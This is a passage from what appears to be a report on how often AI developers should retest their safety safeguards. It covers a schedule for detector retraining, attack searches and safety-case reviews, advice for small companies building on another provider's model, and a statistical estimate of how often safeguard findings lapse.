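| Every month | Detectors, which the developer should also retrain | Evidence: in the last month of Piet and colleagues' data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly. The data are from 2023 |
| Every week in the first month after a major release, then every month | New attack searches by skilled people | Judgement, using the illustrative half-life and the early attacks on Fable 5 |
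| Every three months | Who uses the system and for what, with separate failure rates for sensitive requests | Judgement: the speed of context drift varies too much between products |
| Every six months | The whole safety case and its assumptions, with outside reviewers | The EU code sets six months for the most capable models. The interval and the use of outsiders are judgement |

A small company that builds on someone else's model can't test the weights before their release and may not be able to afford monthly attack searches. It should first pay for the tests before each change and the daily automated test, because these catch changes that it or its provider makes. It can also firmly limit what its assistant can do, so fewer of its claims depend on a safeguard that attackers might break.

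After a year, a developer can start to replace the illustrative half-life with its own record. If its attack searches overturned a safeguard finding twice in 12 months, the rate is about 0.17 a month, and keeping the risk to 10% means testing every 19 days. But two lapses are too few to estimate a rate well. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.6 a month, which corresponds to testing anywhere from every 5 days to every 5 months. If developers published the dates on which their findings lapsed, they could combine their records and get a useful estimate much sooner.
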